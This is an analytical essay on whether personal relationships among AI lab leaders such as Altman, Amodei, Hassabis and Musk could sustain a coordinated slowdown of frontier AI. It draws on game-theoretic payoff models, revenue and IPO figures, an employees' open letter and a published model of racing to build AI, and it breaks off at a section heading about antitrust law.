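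Despite the hostility, Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly endorsed Amodei's call to slow the development of frontier AI in September 2026. Two months later, on the day before Anthropic's listing, a moderator asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe. He said he did not know, and he thought Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

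### Investments and contracts between rivals

Hassabis was an early personal investor in Anthropic, according to people cited in the Financial Times' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor* (May 2026). The article does not give the amount or date. People close to Anthropic told the newspaper that Amodei regards Hassabis as a role model. Hassabis also invested in Inflection AI, which Suleyman launched after leaving Google, and in a company founded by another long-time colleague, David Silver. Since 2021, former DeepMind researchers have founded more than a dozen companies and raised at least $14 billion, with some backing from Hassabis.

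Google's investment is far larger. The New York Times reported in March 2025, from court filings, that Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic. Under an agreement of March 2026, Google's parent, Alphabet, may buy up to $10 billion more of Anthropic's stock alongside the public offering, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. The investment gives Google little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for the offering, strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. The seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, through a company that initially has no other members. A separate trust elects a majority of the directors. On ordinary questions, four founders can cast the founders' whole block of votes, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

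A company that owns a stake in a rival may lose less by holding back. If Google slowed down and Anthropic took the business it gave up, Google would recover part of the loss as a shareholder. But with a 14 per cent stake, it would recover only about a seventh of whatever Anthropic gained, and nothing from what went to OpenAI or anyone else. The stake gives Google some incentive to slow down, but a small one compared with what it would lose.

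Musk's tie to Anthropic is a contract. In February 2026, the month SpaceX acquired xAI, he called Anthropic evil and claimed that it hated Western civilisation. On 6 May SpaceX announced that Anthropic would take over the full capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either party can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since said in its registration statement that it expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from Nvidia and SpaceXAI, the merged business.

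The contract gives Musk leverage over Anthropic that no other rival has. He could withdraw a large block of its computing power within three months, though he would lose about $15 billion a year in income. Nothing public suggests that either side has discussed using the contract to slow anything down. The agreement shows that two people can do business on a very large scale within weeks of one calling the other's company evil, if each gets something he wants and the terms are in writing.

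### Which ties still carry trust

The table sets out the five pairs that matter most, with the kind of evidence behind each.

| Pair | Shared past | Break | Latest known contact | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Amodei | OpenAI, 2016 to 2020 | Amodei left to found Anthropic; open feud in 2026 | Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, September 2026; said in November that he did not know if Anthropic was safe | Leaked message and public statements; unnamed insiders for the quarrels before 2021 |
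| Altman and Musk | Co-chairs of OpenAI from 2015 | Musk left the board in 2018 and later sued | Trial of April and May 2026; both endorsed Amodei's call that September | Sworn testimony, emails, texts |
| Amodei and Hassabis | Both worked for Google, in separate laboratories; Hassabis invested in Anthropic | None reported, though they compete | Hassabis publicly backed Amodei, September 2026 | Public statement; unnamed sources for the investment |
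| Hassabis and Suleyman | Co-founders of DeepMind, 2010 | Suleyman left DeepMind in 2019 and now runs Microsoft's AI division | Hassabis's investment in Inflection AI, date unreported | Unnamed sources for the investment |
| Musk and Hassabis | Musk backed DeepMind | Sale to Google, 2014 | Separate endorsements of Amodei, September 2026 | Trade-press timeline; public statements |

People show trust when they give someone something valuable that they could not easily force that person to return. By that measure, the strongest ties are between people at the same company. The seven founders of Anthropic left secure jobs together and, nearly six years later, have pooled their votes. Altman and Brockman have stayed together through a dismissal, a lawsuit and the departure of most of their co-founders.

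Hassabis and Amodei are the best example of good relations between leaders of rival companies. Hassabis reportedly invested his own money in Anthropic, and when Amodei called for a slowdown, Hassabis said that the direction was correct but the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). However, the evidence for the investment comes from anonymous sources, and his stake has grown enormously, which also gives him a reason to speak well of the company. His investment in Inflection suggests that he and Suleyman parted on tolerable terms, but it is weak evidence of how they would deal with each other now that Suleyman runs a competing division at Microsoft.

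Altman, Amodei and Musk know one another very well, which is much of the reason they do not trust one another. Amodei's distrust of Altman comes from years of working for him, and Musk's comes from having funded the company that Altman now runs. Each could probably predict how the others would negotiate better than any outsider could. But Altman's answer in November suggests that none of them can tell what is happening inside the others' laboratories.

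## The case that personal ties could carry an agreement to hold back

At Davos in January 2026, on stage with Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei said that competition with China was the main reason laboratories could not simply slow down. If America refused to sell China advanced chips, he said, the matter would come down to "competition between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out. SmarterX quotes the remark, and a World Economic Forum transcript of the same session records Amodei saying that people can address the risk from AI "if we all work together".

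In July, two months after losing his case against OpenAI, Elon Musk told The Economist that he and Sam Altman might have to "set aside our personal differences for the good of the world". He wanted the leading companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and to give competitors a week or two to review each new model before release so that they could "keep each other honest". The government would act only if a company left a known problem unaddressed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He would have included Chinese laboratories in the reviews (Asianet Newsable, *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks*). But he did not propose a slowdown, and said in the same interview that progress was so fast that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't" (MyJoyOnline, *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount*).

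Altman has been about as willing. Welch's *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a 'Bully'* (2026) reports that in October he called Musk a bully but said he would "of course" still work with him, and spoke of a "window" in which AI companies could band together. A few weeks earlier he had written that companies should not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* shows that he was talking mainly about safety work each company can do by itself, such as writing a safety case before a large training run. He said international coordination would need government support.

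These remarks show that the leaders are willing to talk, but none of the three has explained why talking would be enough. The full argument has to be pieced together from an economist's theory of small groups, elementary game theory and comments by people inside the laboratories. It concerns coordinated restraint, in which several laboratories withhold work or slow down, each on the understanding that the others will do the same. The claim is that the leaders and their senior staff could form a restraint network, a group of people who know one another well enough to agree to hold something back and to notice who breaks the agreement.

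### A small group that can watch itself

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in a large group will usually not contribute to something that benefits all of them, because each can enjoy it without contributing. Small groups do better, sometimes because one member gains so much that it will provide the benefit alone. In a somewhat larger group no member would do that, but the group is still small enough for each to notice whether the others are contributing. Olson also thought that social pressure works mainly among people who know each other.

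The laboratories fit Olson's description of a group whose members can notice one another. A pact among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI would need the consent of perhaps five people, most of whom have each other's phone numbers. Five is probably a slight undercount, since Hassabis answers to Alphabet's management and cannot commit Google alone. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has written that coordination between American laboratories is feasible and "could potentially be straightforward", though he considers an arms race with China the much larger danger. Some people dislike the idea because the group is so small. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September that a handful of laboratories in one country would set the limits for everybody, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

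Olson added, however, that companies in the same market generally need all their competitors to join when they try to act together, because anyone who stays out can take the business the others give up. That gives the last company to agree a very strong bargaining position, like the one Joliot had in 1939.

Personal ties are supposed to help by making a broken promise visible and harmful to whoever breaks it. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, describes how New York diamond dealers make large deals by word of mouth, settle disputes privately and shun people who break their word. But a dealer whom the others shun can hardly trade, whereas a laboratory that broke a promise to its rivals would keep its customers. The harm to a laboratory would have to come mostly from its own employees, who might resign or go to a competitor. This is an inference, but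 Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic makes it plausible.

Employees could also watch for violations. AnnaLee Saxenian found in *Regional Advantage* (1994) that engineers in Silicon Valley changed employers often and kept trading technical information with old colleagues at competing firms. Many AI researchers have changed employers in the same way. A large training run occupies many people and chips for months, and at least one of those people probably has a close friend at a rival laboratory who would notice that they had become busy. Some employees who resign also speak publicly. Two researchers left Anthropic within a few weeks of each other in the late summer of 2026. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon warned of a race to build systems that companies "may not be able to control", and that Jon Benton said AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

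However, Coxon and Benton gave their opinion of a whole industry, while a pact would need someone to report that a particular company had started a particular run. An employee who told a friend this would probably be breaking a confidentiality agreement, and the friend's employer might face a lawsuit like the one xAI brought against OpenAI. Gossip is also unreliable. In 1939, for example, Rabi mistakenly reported a leak.

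### Two laboratories

How much personal ties could achieve depends on what each laboratory would gain by cheating. Suppose there are only two laboratories, and each must either hold back or race. The numbers below are one laboratory's payoffs, in arbitrary units, and include everything its leader cares about, such as money, safety and reputation.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
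| It holds back | 8 | 0 |
| It races | T | 4 |

Both laboratories prefer joint restraint (a payoff of 8) to joint racing (4), and neither wants to hold back alone (0). The outcome depends on T, the payoff for racing while the other holds back.

Take T = 6 first. A leader who thinks the other will hold back with probability p expects

- 8p + 0(1 − p) = 8p from holding back
- 6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p from racing.

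Holding back is the better choice when 8p is at least 4 + 2p, that is, when p is at least 2/3. For any T below 8 the threshold is 4/(12 − T), so at T = 7 the leader would have to be 80 per cent sure that the other side will hold back. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the other will do.

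If T is 10, trust is no longer enough, because the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma. A laboratory that is certain its rival will hold back gets 10 by racing and 8 by holding back. If the rival races, the laboratory gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

Restraint can still survive a prisoner's dilemma if the laboratories face the same choice again and again. Suppose each holds back as long as the other has always done so, and races for good after the first breach. Let δ be the weight a leader gives to the next round compared with this one. It is below 1 because leaders are impatient and because there may not be a next round. Then

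- keeping the agreement is worth 8 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 8/(1 − δ)
- breaking it is worth 10 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 10 + 4δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when 8 ≥ 10 − 6δ, so δ must be at least 1/3. A cheat gains 2 once and loses 4 in every later round. For any T above 8, δ must be at least (T − 8)/(T − 4).

One third is a low threshold, and the case for personal ties looks best here. But that figure holds only if the other side notices a breach at once. If noticing takes k rounds, the cheat collects 10 in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. A delay of two rounds raises the required weight from 0.33 to about 0.58, and a delay of four raises it to 0.76.

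### Which numbers friendship can change

In this example, personal ties could plausibly affect p, since a leader who knows the other well may be readier to believe a promise. Ties could also shorten the delay before anyone notices a breach, and raise δ by giving a leader more reason to expect further dealings with the same people.

Personal ties could also lower T, the payoff from racing alone. If a leader who betrays the other side loses friends, employees and reputation worth the equivalent of 4, then racing alone is worth 6 instead of 10, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. This is the largest effect friendship could have, but also the least certain, because much of the shame would fall on the leader, while most of the profit would go to shareholders, who don't share those ties. Amodei has given a different reason for thinking that T is modest. In his September essay,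 which the Los Angeles Times quotes, he argued that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He was writing about rival countries, but if he is right, the same ought to hold for rival companies.

Friendship has little effect on the size of the prize. Many people in the laboratories expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. A leader who thinks this would let the first company pull away from the rest will put T much higher. At T = 20, the required weight on the future is 3/4. The same belief also lowers δ, because the contest may end soon if one company can win it outright. If a leader thinks there is an even chance that this round will be the last, δ cannot be above one half.

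More laboratories also make an agreement harder. If T is again 6 and one racer is enough to spoil the agreement for everybody, a laboratory with four rivals has to be two-thirds sure that all four will hold back. If it judges each rival separately, it must be about 90 per cent sure of each one. A leader could perhaps be that sure of one old friend, but probably not of each of four competitors.

Gossip will produce some false alarms. If a mistaken rumour ends the agreement in one round out of ten, restraint will last ten rounds on average even if nobody cheats. Musk's regular calls might help by giving leaders a chance to ask before retaliating. His early reviews would detect less, because they would cover only models that a company meant to release. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI has pointed out that if rules apply only to public models, the most advanced capabilities may move into private systems.

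### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, is the best evidence that people in the laboratories see themselves in something like an assurance game. "Pacing" came into use that year to mean slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

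The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi stresses this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post that strongly endorses the letter, and suggests that so many people could sign because the wording was narrow. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, counts 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. About three quarters therefore came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose leaders have quarrelled most openly. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

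Amodei and four other founders of Anthropic signed the letter. So did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, the two most senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta's Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, and Leike. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), so the push did not come only from staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

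Schulman said in a comment that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In an assurance game, a laboratory's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. If both leaders privately want to hold back but neither knows that about the other, both may race. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, said that coordination becomes possible once people in America, China and the various laboratories see that the others also think they need to slow down. Schulman wanted the laboratories to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved, which makes him the signatory closest to the case for personal ties.

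The letter created fairly limited common knowledge, though. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. The request was also addressed to Washington and not to the other laboratories, which is an odd choice for people who believe the laboratories can settle the matter among themselves.

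### A shared fear is not a shared forecast

Axios calls the laboratories' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance game equally well, since holding back alone gives the worst outcome in both. The two games differ in what a leader would do if he were certain that his rivals were holding back, and nobody has ever had that certainty. Public statements do not show which game it is, because a leader who wants to hold back if others do would call for a joint slowdown, and so would one who hopes the others will slow down while he does not.

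Fear of the technology helps. If leaders decide that a race is more dangerous than they had thought, and the value of joint racing falls from 4 to 2, then at T = 6 the required confidence falls from two thirds to one half. But some of these leaders' fear is of what a rival would do with the technology, as with Amodei's reported fear of Altman. For a leader with that fear, holding back while the rival races is worse than merely losing. If that outcome is worth −4 instead of 0, and joint racing is still worth 4, the required confidence rises from two thirds to 80 per cent. So two leaders who fear AI equally can need different amounts of reassurance.

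However afraid a leader is, he cannot know from that fear what the other will do. Sharma argues that a company will find restraint hard to sustain if it believes a rival is still accelerating. Joliot accepted the principle of Szilard's pact and still published, even though the two men did not have the years of distrust that Amodei and Altman have.

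## The case that rivalry and money rule it out

Murgia argues that distrust between OpenAI and Anthropic is a large part of why both companies race. Her Financial Times commentary, *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, appeared days after Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. In her account, each company believes it should be the one to build powerful AI because its rival is flawed, so each expects that slowing down would leave the world worse off. A former Anthropic researcher described the attitude to her as hubris and "fear that the next guy will do it even worse". That is one unnamed person's view, but it fits the companies' history. OpenAI's founders wanted somebody other than Google to build powerful AI first, and Anthropic's founders thought the technology needed a more responsible steward than OpenAI.

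Other journalists reached similar conclusions earlier in the year. QOSHE's *The AI Industry Is Run By People Who Despise Each Other* (2026), a repost of an April column, opens with the leaders talking about working things out together, including Amodei's wish to "encourage coordination". After Amodei's leaked message about OpenAI in March, Goldman asked how much cooperation on safety anyone could realistically expect from two leaders who so obviously could not get along.

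In the week before Murgia wrote, OpenAI claimed to have solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A quarrel over credit followed at once, because a New York mathematician and a collaborator at Anthropic had been close to a solution. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars and used about 10,000 AI agents. The French physicists also feared losing priority in 1939, but they had far less money at stake.

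The other episode is Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February. OpenAI signed its own deal within hours, Murgia writes, and Google followed. Anthropic held back alone and its rivals took the business, as the pessimists predict. Yet Anthropic's sales kept growing quickly that spring. Holding back on one contract did not ruin the company, but holding back a whole generation of models would cost much more.

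### Distrust that comes from experience

In 1939, Fermi and the French misjudged how many laboratories were looking for secondary neutrons, and one accurate letter could have corrected them. Information is less useful to Amodei and Altman. Amodei believes that Altman made conflicting promises to him and to Brockman and Sutskever, so another promise from Altman would not reassure him much.

Laplace's rule of succession, a rule of thumb in probability, shows how much harder this kind of distrust is to repair. It puts the chance that somebody keeps the next promise at (k + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past promises and k the number kept. For a stranger with no record, the chance is 1/2, and one kept promise raises it to 2/3, which is exactly the confidence a leader in the two-laboratory example needs when racing alone is worth 6. After three broken promises and none kept, the chance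 is 1/5, and it takes seven kept promises in a row to raise it to 2/3.

The rule is crude, since it gives a promise about who runs a department the same weight as one about a training run. It probably makes repair look too easy, though, because a leader can rarely see whether a rival has kept a promise about work inside the rival's laboratory. No break between Hassabis and Amodei has been reported, so the argument does not apply to them. But an agreement would need Altman to cover OpenAI and Musk to cover SpaceXAI.

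### What the leading company wins

The argument from money starts with the claim that the company with the best model wins customers, staff and capital from its rivals. Revenue in 2026 supports this. AI companies usually report annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Goldman gives OpenAI's figures for the end of 2025 and of February 2026, and Anthropic's for early March. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's figure for the end of 2025. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in September that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month before. Anthropic's last figure is four times the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

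| Annualised revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | $9 billion |
| Late February to early March 2026 | $25 billion | over $19 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about $50 billion | about $67 billion |

The companies calculate these numbers differently, so the last row is only a rough comparison. Actual revenue points in the same direction. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, which makes about $33 billion in nine months. OpenAI forecasts $35 billion for all of 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. A year earlier, OpenAI was about three times as large as Anthropic.

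Goldman attributes much of Anthropic's rise to its coding models, but the advantage did not last long. thezvi says Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, slow by its own standards, and thinks the main reason was that its models had fallen behind for a time while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed users. He also mentions seasonal demand and customers' worries about data retention, so the effect of model quality alone is uncertain. If he is broadly right, a laboratory that delayed a model by six months while its rivals did not would start losing business before the delay was over.

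Money also went to the company that was ahead. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The stock opened at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). It closed just over $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. By early December the company's value had slipped to about $1.4 trillion, according to World Journal's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, a Chinese-language summary of a Financial Times report.

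OpenAI, valued at about $850 billion in March, set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and six people told the Financial Times that it was struggling to raise even that. World Journal puts OpenAI's operating loss last quarter at about $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic. OpenAI says its annualised revenue grew by 70 per cent in the third quarter and its number of business customers doubled. But while it is losing billions of dollars a month, it has to keep persuading investors to fund it, and a voluntary slowdown would make that harder.

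Anthropic has more money in hand but has promised to spend a great deal. The Korea Times puts its computing commitments at nearly $900 billion. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, counted about $450 billion in cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. These agreements include $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its costs are fixed, so slower growth could strain its finances and raise its risk of default.

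This makes a long slowdown expensive, but not impossible. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the share sale brought in about $79 billion more. It would also keep selling its existing models while it delayed the next one. It could therefore afford a delay of several months, provided its rivals did not use the time to take its customers.

### The people who are not part of the friendship

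Even if the leaders trusted one another, they would have to answer to people who had no part in the agreement. Hassabis needs Alphabet's consent, and Altman needs new investors. Amodei has more protection than either of them because of the block of votes held by Anthropic's founders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which by law must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Its shareholders would find it hard to remove Amodei for going slowly.

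But shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to pay staff in stock. The Korea Times reports that the seven founders own about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. A leader may sincerely believe he would give up money for safety, but he would be giving up the money of colleagues, employees and pension funds as well as his own.

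David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race while admitting that capability might outpace safety. Investors who paid $83 a share after reading those 93 pages knew about the danger. They may accept precautions, but they are less likely to want the company to fall behind.

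### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

The best evidence for the pessimists comes from Anthropic, the company that has talked most about restraint. In 2023 it first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a unilateral commitment to have stronger safeguards ready as its models became more capable. Murgia describes the policy as a pledge to halt or withhold models if Anthropic could not guarantee proper safety measures in advance.

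Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Goldman writes that Anthropic would no longer unilaterally hold back from developing a model simply because it did not yet know how to make that model safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Murgia reports that the company's reasons were pressure from competitors and a loss of faith in unilateral pledges.

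The condition matters more than the change of tone, because at most one company can have a significant lead over all the others, and in a close race none does. If every laboratory adopted the same rule, none would pause when the race was tightest, which is also when each would be under the most pressure to cut corners. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has loosened its rules. In 2024 it removed an explicit ban on military uses from its policies, as Goldman notes, although that ban limited what customers could do with its models and did not affect how fast it built them.

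According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said in June that it would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs" near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. In thezvi's reading of its October prospectus, Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, apart from admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. The company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not succeed in "closing the loop", which thezvi equates with recursive self-improvement.

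A company can be sued over its prospectus, so Anthropic had reason to write its own carefully. It also had reason to list every danger it could think of, because leaving out a risk gets a company into more trouble than exaggerating one. On the day of the listing, Amodei made a much bolder promise. He said Anthropic would pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams. So the company still sometimes holds back on its own, for weeks at least, though it has withdrawn its general promise to do so.

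The revision is strong evidence that a laboratory will not keep an open-ended promise to stop alone. It is weaker evidence that laboratories would refuse to stop together, since a company that prefers to stop if its rivals do would also refuse to stop alone.

### When the next round may be the last

In the two-laboratory example, when racing alone was worth 10, each leader had to give the next round at least a third of the weight of the present one for the agreement to hold. Suppose that a lead brings so many customers and so much capital that racing alone is worth 15. A leader who cheats then gets 15 instead of 8 once, and 4 instead of 8 in every later round, so the same formula puts the threshold at 7/11, or about 0.64.

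The threshold rises to 0.80 if the other side needs two rounds to notice cheating, and to 0.89 if it needs four. Even with immediate detection, a perfectly patient leader would cheat if he thought there was more than about a 36 per cent chance that the present round was the last. A leader who expects recursive self-improvement within a few years might easily put the chance that high.

Restraint is even harder to sustain when both leaders know when their rivalry will end. Suppose they know there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither can be punished later for cheating, so each does better by racing. Since both will race in the tenth round whatever happens, holding back in the ninth brings no later benefit, and both race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the two leaders will race from the first, even if both would prefer joint restraint.

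No laboratory knows when AI systems will start building their successors, so the argument does not apply exactly. It also assumes that each leader is certain the other will reason this way. If each thinks the other might be someone who keeps his word as long as others keep theirs, both may hold back until quite near the end, because neither wants to be the first to destroy that possibility. Knowing each other personally could give leaders this belief, though knowing Altman has had the opposite effect on Amodei.

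### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that it can hurt when laboratories know what the others are doing, while the case for personal ties assumes that it helps. Their finding comes from a mathematical model they built at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, long before today's laboratories were racing.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e measures the enmity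 between teams: at e = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team then chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose. The answer depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, everyone chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that is above 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), with the same limit.
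- If everyone knows everything, the strongest team wins and sets its safety at Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second.

The third formula closely resembles Anthropic's new condition. A team can be careful without falling behind only when it has a large lead over its rivals.

The table gives the chance of a disaster from their formulas when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
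|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Danger rises with the number of teams in every column, and it falls as enmity decreases. It is always lowest when the teams don't know who is ahead. Two teams with moderate enmity take full precautions in that case, but run a 42 per cent risk of disaster once both know. A team that knows it is narrowly ahead has to cut precautions to keep its lead.

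There are exceptions. When capability matters much more than cutting corners (a high μ) and each team knows only its own strength, adding teams makes the race safer, because a weak and desperate team is less likely to win. Openness can also help. The laboratories already know a good deal about their own capabilities, so the more useful comparison is between the last two columns, where teams that know their own capabilities also learn everybody else's. This can lower the risk if enmity is low, as the second and fourth rows show. Among bitter rivals it makes no difference at μ = 1 and raises the risk at higher values of μ.

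In this model, close contact therefore helps only if it also reduces enmity, which it has not done for Altman and Amodei. Employees who move between companies carry information about who is ahead, whether or not the leaders like each other.

The model leaves out much that the case for personal ties depends on. The race happens once, the teams cannot make agreements, and they learn about each other's capability but not about whether a rival has kept a promise. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims, and warned that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Their result is a good reason to be careful about which facts rivals share. Reports on how close each company is to its next breakthrough could speed up the race, but a pact needs reports on whether each has kept to an agreed limit. In practice, it would be difficult to show that a company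 has kept to a limit without revealing something about how close it is to a breakthrough.

### The listing that OpenAI put off

Optimists can answer that leaders do sometimes make financial sacrifices. On 11 September 2026 Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year, because "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said he was happy to delay if safety required it. He also defended OpenAI's complicated mix of nonprofit and business, saying the company had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. Giving up a chance to raise money from the public was a real sacrifice, since OpenAI loses billions every month.

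But safety may not have been the only reason. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, and that the fall in SpaceX's shares after its listing was a top consideration. Markets were still unsettled in September, when OpenAI had to tell investors about its much lower revenue figure. Altman announced the postponement more than two months before Anthropic's listing, so TechCentral.ie cannot be right to present it as a result of that listing. Greg Brockman now expects OpenAI to list in 2027, according to La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026).

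Delaying a share sale also does not by itself delay a model, though it may give a company more freedom to slow down later. OpenAI did not ask Anthropic to delay its sale. Anthropic filed its prospectus about six weeks after Altman's interview and sold its shares in November. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from the sale.

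## The case that ties are not enough without law and outside checks

If OpenAI had asked Anthropic to delay a new model, lawyers at both companies would probably have stopped the conversation. American law can treat an agreement between competitors to hold back a product as a crime, even if they mean well. Neither Altman nor Amodei could have checked whether the other was keeping his promise, either.

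People who hold a third position on personal ties start from these two obstacles. They accept that the leaders may sincerely want to slow down and that some may believe one another. But they think a private understanding needs support from outsiders and from the law, because nobody can verify it and it may be illegal. The leaders have come close to this view. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that some of the coordination that would help most is "legally challenging" and will require government support. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman complained that they were making consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

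### Why a pact could break the law

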